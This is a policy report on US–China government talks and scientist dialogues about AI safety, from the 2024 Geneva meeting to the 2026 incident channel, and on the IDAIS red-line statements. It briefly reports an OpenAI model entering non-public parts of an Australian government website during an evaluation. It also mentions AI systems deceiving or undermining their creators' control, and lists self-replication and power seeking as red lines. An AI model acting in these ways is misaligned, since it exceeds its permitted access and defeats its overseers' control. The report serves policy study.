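# US–China Government Talks on AI and Unofficial Scientist Dialogues: What Each Has Done for Safety

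## How official and unofficial diplomacy work

US and Chinese officials discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on behalf of their governments, and first met on this subject in Geneva in May 2024. Scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries also meet unofficially, on their own behalf. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described an informal network of these unofficial dialogues at think tanks and universities that was already active before the two presidents met that September. Official and unofficial participants both discuss AI safety, which means keeping very capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended.

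The US and China matter most here because they are among the leaders in building the most powerful, and so potentially most dangerous, AI systems. Their poor relations also make them less likely to share safety information unprompted. For these reasons, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, consider talks that include both countries especially valuable.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

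The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two diplomacy" in 1981, and diplomats have classified their meetings by numbered track ever since. The tracks differ in who attends, whom the attendees can commit, and what they publish.

Track I means talks between officials who speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. The US State Department's *Formal diplomacy* page lists written documents, meetings, summits and visits as the usual forms. After a meeting, each government tends to issue a readout, its own summary, which may differ from the other side's. Talks succeed when they produce a deliverable, a concrete result such as a joint statement, a commitment or a new body.

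Track II dialogues bring together people who speak for themselves and cannot bind anyone to an agreement. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials, but they take part in a private capacity, so they cannot bind anyone either.

| | Track I | Track 1.5 | Track II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Serving officials, under instructions | Serving officials in a private capacity, with outside experts | Scientists, scholars, former officials |
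| Whom they can commit | Their governments | No one | No one |
| What they publish | A readout from each side, sometimes a joint text | Usually little | Often nothing, or a summary that names no speakers; sometimes a signed statement |
| Example | Geneva talks, May 2024 | China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, Beijing, August 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |

Real meetings fit these categories loosely. Peter Jones, a practitioner, notes in his standard handbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) that "Track Two" participants range from complete outsiders, through people very close to their governments, to officials acting privately. The two sides of a meeting can also differ in how close they are to government. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, lists government departments and local governments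 on the Chinese side but only the Asia Society, a non-profit, on the American side. Guest and colleagues expect the same imbalance in AI dialogues, since Beijing has more control over its universities and companies than Washington has over its own. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds advanced models with state money and arguably has no US equivalent. Whether anyone present can bind a government is therefore a better guide to what a meeting can do than who attends.

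### The official route

Official talks start with a mandate from a leader. Without one, officials have little reason to spend time on a rival's AI policy and no authority to offer the rival anything. Presidents Biden and Xi gave such a mandate in November 2023, and the Geneva meeting followed half a year later (Xu and Sun, 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). A summit in Beijing in May 2026 produced another (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A new president can drop a mandate. A dispute over another issue can also suspend it, which arms-control scholars call linkage. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) gives the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan as examples, and asks whether trade, the South China Sea or Xinjiang would have the same effect on talks with China.

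Each government then puts together a delegation from several agencies, typically foreign affairs, national security, commerce and technology. If these agencies have not settled their differences before the talks, the delegation can do little except recite positions. The delegation also needs someone who understands safety evaluations (tests of an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, usually before release), or it cannot negotiate about them.

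The next step is to make a commitment, and leaders can easily meet without making one. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington with no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. But before the summit, US officials had announced plans for an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

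A commitment makes AI safer only if it changes what someone does. An incident channel needs staff at both ends and a shared understanding of what counts as an incident. For a promise about safety evaluations to work, each government has to get its companies to run them, and the other side needs some way to check. Carrying out a commitment is the easiest stage to neglect because the leaders have already received the publicity for making it.

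Talks that never produce a commitment may still be useful to the participants. The former officials in Chow's article value them because Washington can learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But that is a benefit to US security, and Beijing presumably knows this, which gives its delegates a reason to say less.

### The unofficial route

People who cannot commit a government have to work through people who can. Advocates of Track II are often vague about how. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, written for donors, complains of talk about "building trust" that never explains how trust between participants changes what a state does. Spelled out, the route looks something like this:

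1. Participants talk in private. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, holds that the absence of officials can make such talk more open and help it past an impasse. This fails if one side cannot speak freely, or if the wrong people come. Xu and Sun observed that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military specialists, with few scientists or company staff.
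2. They settle on shared terms and draft proposals. Some AI safety terms carry different shades of meaning in English and Chinese, so people can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Guest and colleagues recommend a joint glossary, which seems to have helped US–China cooperation on nuclear security.
3. They brief officials at home. USIP calls this "transfer" and lists confidential briefings, memos, speeches and op-eds. It fails when participants know nobody in government, or when officials resent them.
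4. A government adopts the proposal. It then enters the official route, with all the weak points of that route still ahead.

Resentment among officials is an obstacle. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) quotes George Shultz, US Secretary of State in the 1980s, who was "somewhat leery" of unofficial talks because they might confuse others about where the United States stood. Still, the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as unofficial talks (Track II) and finished as official ones (Track I). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says unofficial meetings can also keep a conversation going when official ties are dormant. It cites a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons that brought Chinese and American officials and experts together from 2004 to 2019.

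Unofficial dialogues on AI can also influence companies without going through governments. Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations. A senior researcher persuaded at a dialogue could, for example, change how their company tests its models. A public statement may also help. If each side holds back on safety because it believes the other will not reciprocate, evidence that experts in both countries are worried weakens that excuse.

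### Benefits and risks of safety dialogues

Guest, Aird and Heide wrote their 2023 guide mainly for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They intended it for people who organise or fund such meetings, and focused on those where technical experts from at least the US and China, none of them representing a government, discuss catastrophic risks from AI systems that don't behave as their developers intended. They expect that participants and their institutions would come to understand the risks better and worry about them more, and that the meetings could be a step towards deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or an international regulator.

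They also describe three ways to do harm, one of which is hype. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe generally include the claim that AI will be very powerful, and some listeners remember only that claim. They report repeatedly seeing people become more eager for their own group to build the technology faster after hearing about large-scale risks. They suggest that facilitators avoid discussing military uses, which make people think about winning.

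Participants may also lose influence at home if colleagues see them as dealing with an adversary or officials suspect them of running a private foreign policy. Finally, technical insights could leak. Guest and colleagues think this risk is easy to overstate, since a researcher who wants to spread an idea can publish it. Their argument is weaker for people whose employers do not publish, though those employers have commercial reasons to stop staff from sharing technical insights.

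Because of these dangers, they recommend neutral funding, a neutral venue such as Singapore or Switzerland, and a rule that participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also suggest inviting third countries, which makes a meeting look less like a superpower contest. But a Chinese participant might reasonably feel outnumbered, because India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that was neither the US, China nor a clear US ally.

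Guest and colleagues based their advice on Jones's handbook, a 2010 guide to Track II peacemaking by Heidi and Guy Burgess, and histories of earlier scientific meetings. Jones describes a deadlock between two delegations. Each thought its own side's politics messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones got them moving again by pointing this out. The same thing could plausibly happen between Washington and Beijing. But both handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often within one country, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited experience of safety dialogues. Their recommendations are sensible analogies, but nobody had tested them on AI at the time of writing.

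### The Pugwash precedent

The analogy they use most is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). They came as individuals, at a time when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss such things. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat.

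The best-documented claim for unofficial diplomacy's influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and from 1974 to one. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. The cheapest way to counter a missile shield is to build more missiles, so shields would speed up the arms race. A shield also works best against the weakened retaliation of an enemy that has already been hit, so in a crisis both sides would be tempted to strike first. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), the Americans argued to Soviet colleagues in conversations in 1964 that the systems would not stop a determined adversary anyway, and proposed a treaty.

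Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was unconvinced at first and argued for missile defence at the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India (British Pugwash, 2025). *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 case study, finds that he was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. He and his colleagues had connections to the Soviet leadership, and the Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972.

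The case study grades the evidence for each step in Pugwash's possible influence on this outcome. It finds strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but weak evidence that the scientists would not have changed their minds otherwise, and weak evidence that they then persuaded their government. It finds no sign that Pugwash produced the idea. The case study considers it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already given up on missile defence as unworkable and would have signed anyway.

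Other scholars divide the credit differently. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, mainly credits a community of experts in the United States whose ideas became Washington's negotiating position and then spread to Moscow. Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) notes that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash directly. Millionshchikov did too, in a 1972 memorandum that also credited it with five other agreements. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) mention in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he wrote the memorandum to justify continued state support, so he had a reason to overstate Pugwash's role. Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant records remain classified. Pugwash probably helped, but the available evidence cannot show that it was necessary.

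The case study attributes whatever success there was to access to leaders, trust built over frequent meetings, and a moment when the government already leaned towards the proposal. These conditions don't necessarily hold for AI. Evangelista doubts that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are as special as Soviet–American ones were, because the two countries now have so many other contacts. He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders. As for the favourable moment, American physicists were telling Moscow that missile defence would not work, so it had little to lose by giving it up. AI safety researchers have to deliver roughly the opposite message, that the technology may work too well.

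Another difference is that governments owned the missiles, so a small group around the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev could decide whether to limit them. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government must get those companies to keep any promise it makes. The treaty came eight years after the conversations of 1964, twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, and Xu and Sun warn that diplomacy may be too slow for AI.

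No measure of an AI model's danger is as simple as a count of missile sites. Guest and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities and have outsiders audit them. The survey seems to have reached only experts in the West, and the researchers who ran it acknowledged that abstract wording may have produced some of the agreement. In 2023 it was still unclear whether Chinese experts would endorse the same measures, and in what concrete form, and Guest and colleagues listed this as a topic for a dialogue.

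## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

### The Geneva meeting

Official US–China talks on AI began with a one-day meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. Before the Geneva meeting, the White House promised only that the two sides would "exchange views" on those risks. The meeting produced no decisions, deliverable or joint statement. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) noted that people had expected this outcome.

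Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side, which included other officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, with officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

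Each government then published its own readout. The American one is *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| What the sides exchanged | Approaches to AI safety and risk management | Views on risks, governance measures, and ways to use AI for economic and social development |
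| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and should help developing countries too | AI should be people-centred, "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Global governance | Keep building "global consensus" | The United Nations should lead, with widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

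Each government left the other's complaint out of its own readout. The Chinese word translated as "pressure", *daya*, is closer to "suppression", so the original is somewhat harsher than the translation. The one shared conclusion about AI itself, that it brings both opportunities and risks, appears only in the Chinese readout and is so general that the two governments could have agreed on it without meeting.

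The usual explanation is that the two delegations had different expertise and aims. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. The list of Chinese agencies complicates this account a little because it includes the bodies that regulate and promote AI, although a regional diplomat led them. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which is hard to reconcile with two readouts that never mention the military.

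Early assessments of the talks were more favorable than later ones. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore institute, treated the meeting as a useful precedent, given how tense relations were. Singer, writing two years later, thinks the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress. These judgments are compatible because the value of a precedent depends on whether anyone follows it.

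### The nuclear statement and the missing second round

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not cover AI in conventional weapons, or prevent either military from using AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or targeting, any of which could influence what the person making the nuclear decision believes. According to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would like the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there.

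The statement was more of a step for China than for the United States, which had made the same commitment in 2022. In May 2024 a State Department official was still urging Beijing to match it, according to RSIS. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the agreement a big victory for Biden, after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. MacCarthy and Schonander are less impressed, noting that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the leaders negotiated only when and where to announce a policy each already favoured. That probably understates the statement's value, because leaders face consequences for dropping a public promise. However, the statement included no way to verify compliance.

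AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. The talks did come before the statement, but neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, and the officials responsible for those weapons do not seem to have attended.

Geopolitechs reported at the time that the two governments had agreed to hold a second round, but they never held it. AI Safety China wrote in May 2026 that the governments had not formally discussed AI risks since Geneva. RSIS had warned that Trump might suspend the talks if he won the 2024 election, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes his administration as lukewarm about reviving them and more interested in negotiating over chips. But Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva, so Trump cannot be the whole explanation. The Americans wanted to talk about extreme risks and the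 Chinese about export controls, and the first meeting gave neither side much reason to meet again soon.

### The restart in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for official talks. Hackers with such a model could attack banks in either country, so both governments now had a reason to fear third parties. Beijing also had a grievance, because Anthropic's programme for helping defenders use Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

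Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its readout, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a television interview that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Next Web reported no schedule, working group or signed text. Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

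The first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman discussed tariffs, a trade council and an investment council before mentioning the AI dialogue in one sentence. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the meetings to work on the incident channel.

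Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. It ended without a formal AI agreement, but both governments published summaries announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026". The White House also called the forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the dialogue to hypothetical future systems.

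The November exchange may not have happened as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had announced no date for one. Bessent had said the Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The presidents met there on 19 November, and neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions a session of AI officials. Unless the officials met unannounced, the exchange consisted of whatever the presidents said to each other about AI.

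Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, the meeting's public agenda was about tariffs.

### From diplomats to economic officials

The move from foreign ministries to trade negotiators put more senior officials in charge of the talks. RSIS described the Geneva delegates as mid-level officials. In 2026 the leads were Bessent, a cabinet member, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for China's economic relations with the United States. The move also added AI to trade consultations that met regularly and had reached their eighth round by September. The Geneva channel met only once.

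On the other hand, the same officials now discuss AI incidents and bargain over tariffs and export controls, which makes it easier for either side to trade one issue for another or to suspend all the talks at once. Almost every analyst who supports the AI talks wants to keep them separate from negotiations over chips, which is harder to do within trade consultations.

The talks may also have lost technical expertise. The Commerce Ministry's account of the New York session named no technical agency, and neither government announced that technical experts attended. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had asked for delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. They quoted the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks political authority helps only if both sides also bring people who know AI, cybersecurity and the laboratories.

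The agenda has become more practical, at least on the American side. The Geneva delegates spent part of their one day on global governance, while in November Bessent listed pre-release testing, human judgment and incident alerts. The September wording on AI does not include China's call for the UN to lead.

### What the two governments have confirmed

Bessent has been the main source for what the 2026 talks are supposed to do, and Beijing has confirmed only some of it.

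| Commitment | Who reported it | Does China confirm it? | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | White House, September 2026 | Yes | Who attends and how often |
| An incident channel | White House, September 2026 | Yes | Alert threshold, staffing, duties after an alert |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, as an expectation, November 2026 | Not in its public summary | Which tests, and what each side shares |
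| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent, November 2026 | In part: Xi called for human control of AI in general | What counts as "involvement" and as "major" |

The incident channel is the most concrete item, but it is still largely undefined. Bessent wants each government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found that public statements do not settle what counts as serious, who answers an alert, or what either government must do next. A government that sends an alert might have to shut the model down or share technical details, or it might have no further obligation.

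An incident from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's patient records had been accessed. An AI system had entered a government's computers without permission, but the harm was apparently small and the government was neither American nor Chinese, so it is unclear whether Washington would be expected to call Beijing about such a case.

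Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised the same danger in May. A working channel would help with this, provided that someone answers. In 2024 China-US Focus questioned the value of an AI hotline because earlier US–China crisis lines had worked badly. The September agreement does not resolve that objection, because problems with a crisis line tend to appear only during a crisis.

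### Human control of military AI

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI. He described the rule in three different ways during the interview, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

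The first of these would cover a drone choosing its target, while the last might cover only the order to start a campaign, after which software could select every target in it. "Involved" is equally vague, since it could mean approving each strike, setting the rules beforehand, or watching a screen with the power to intervene. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a major action. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

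China's account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is Xi's proposal, not a report of something both men accepted, and it does not mention military action. It is consistent with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry can confirm an agreement when it wants to, as it did in May, when it backed up Bessent's news of a dialogue within days.

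The 2024 nuclear statement is the firmer of the two commitments on military AI because its wording is fixed and it concerns one identifiable decision, though the new commitment would cover far more. China had also declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on responsible military use of AI that more than 50 other governments supported, which is a reason not to read too much into Bessent's summary.

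### Chips and guardrails

The US government has both loosened and tightened chip controls while talking with China about AI safety. Around the Beijing summit, it eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen summit.

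Singer argues that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, as does Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls. Events in Shenzhen modestly support their view, since Xi still called for coordination on AI safety three days after the new restrictions. But that call commits Beijing to little, and the test will come when safety work requires it to give something up. RSIS doubted in 2024 that anyone could fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship, and including AI in the trade consultations has linked the two more closely.

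Trump's attitude limits what American negotiators can offer. Asked in May about joint guardrails, he said he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while competing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September, just after agreeing to the incident channel, he showed little interest in further guardrails, which he thought could make the United States lose its lead. Bessent likewise presents that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both men seem willing to exchange information and warnings, but neither has offered to slow or restrict an American company in return for any action by China. The UN-led rules that Beijing proposed in Geneva now look less likely than ever.

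### The case for modest technical exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander think negotiators should accept these limits. They propose that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to compare how they test for three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its actions conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to US models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.

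Others want more. McGuire hopes for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to an incident channel, so MacCarthy and Schonander were too pessimistic about what leaders would announce, but they may have been right to doubt that officials would build such a mechanism.

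Their plan could make a difference even if each government does only the testing it would have done anyway, because governments do not yet know how to test these systems well. Singer describes tests in both countries as immature and largely unstandardised, so a better method from one side could improve the other's tests. He also sees more to compare than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has since run its own evaluations for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Singer would still keep some things secret, such as specialised biological knowledge and the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model.

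Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but AI Safety China quotes her warning that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her position fits the Brookings plan, in which neither side has to adopt the other's standards. The exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent expects also fits the plan, but neither government has yet reported one.

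## Scientist dialogues and think-tank meetings

### How IDAIS works

The best-known scientist meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Western and Chinese researchers sign joint statements. Four researchers convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

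Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, hosts the series. Its co-founder Fynn Heide also co-wrote the 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues, so the guide's recommendation of such meetings came partly from someone who organises them. The forum began inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest but does not identify the forum's funders.

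The organisers give no criteria for invitations in their accounts, so the names of the signatories are the best guide to who is invited. Nineteen people signed in 2023 and 32 in 2025, and the four conveners signed every time. Most of the others are computer scientists and governance scholars. A few are former officials, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and several run or work for Chinese AI companies. Safe AI Forum's own staff also sign.

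Participants typically spend the first day discussing technical and political questions, then turn the discussion into a statement and present it to people with power. In Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025 they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice to an international group of policymakers. The organisers describe no similar session with senior American officials, so any influence on Washington depends on what the American participants do when they get home.

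### The four statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories of its statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, to stop uncontrolled development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

In Beijing in March 2024 they became more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able to do or should ever do:

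- Replication and improvement: no system should be able to copy itself, improve itself or create a system at least as capable unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
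- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Most of these concern what a system *can* do, so a company could cross one before anything goes wrong. Safety evaluations are therefore essential. Some of the wording is hard to apply. "Unduly" is open to argument, and the line on cyberattacks applies only above a certain level of damage. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 apparently did little harm, so the incident alone does not show that the model had crossed that line.

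The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries would need to pass an international audit of their AI rules to access global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems stay within the lines and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let outsiders audit its AI rules.

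In Venice that September the signatories worked out the machinery in more detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three proposals:

1. Emergency preparedness. National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response.
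2. Safety assurance. Governments would set early-warning thresholds for a model's capabilities. Models below them would need only limited testing. Above them, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument good enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
3. Verification research. New global funds would pay for ways to check safety claims made by companies, and eventually by other states, without exposing their secrets. Possible tools include audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

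Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, quotes a funding target of a third of AI research and development, while the archived statement has only "a significant fraction". If the signatories dropped the number, they weakened the request they had made in Beijing. Futurism complained that the text was detailed about remedies but fairly vague about the risks and how they might arise.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 partly addresses that complaint. It concentrates on deception and describes cases that researchers had already seen of AI systems undermining their creators' attempts to control them. The earlier statements were mostly about future systems. The Shanghai signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

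IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* announced plans for a fifth meeting in early 2026. There is no public sign that it took place, and in July 2026 the organisers still listed the Shanghai meeting as the latest. The nearest equivalent was an international scientific exchange that Singapore organised in May 2026. It belonged to a different series and had a different purpose, mainly to encourage investment in safety research. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei and Fudan University, including Pan Xudong, who had signed the Shanghai statement.

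### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. Unlike IDAIS participants, who meet in order to publish, they published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years.

In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, Xiao Qian of CISS recalled how the dialogue began. Brookings approached Fu Ying, CISS's founding chair, about a bilateral dialogue after a session on AI governance at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the first round followed three months later. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

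The two teams meet in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The dialogue overlaps with IDAIS, as the Berggruen Institute co-hosted its Venice meeting and Fu Ying has signed three of its statements.

Before early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail, because they showed each side that the other understood the dangers too.

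Participants also compared vocabulary. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue records that the Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, of which they jointly interpreted 25. They discussed the differences between the definitions each government had published, starting with terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", and did not try to write common definitions. The first glossary came out in August 2024, which was quick by the standards of the field, since the five recognised nuclear powers took ten years over theirs.

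They also use scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution writes scenarios about accidents that either military could have caused, so that nobody has to defend their own country. When the teams meet in person, she mixes Americans and Chinese on the same side. She also learned what worried each team from the scenarios it proposed.

The dialogue has had clear limits. Xiao said that new sanctions made talking harder. Schneider noted in 2025 that the US government had published policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. Outsiders can read the glossaries, some interim reports and a few articles, such as Sisson's in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of both delegations. For the rest, they mostly have to rely on what participants say.

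### A dialogue that writes recommendations

Some Track II meetings fall between these two models. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund hold private talks on the digital economy and then publish joint advice to both governments. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round, held in Beijing that October.

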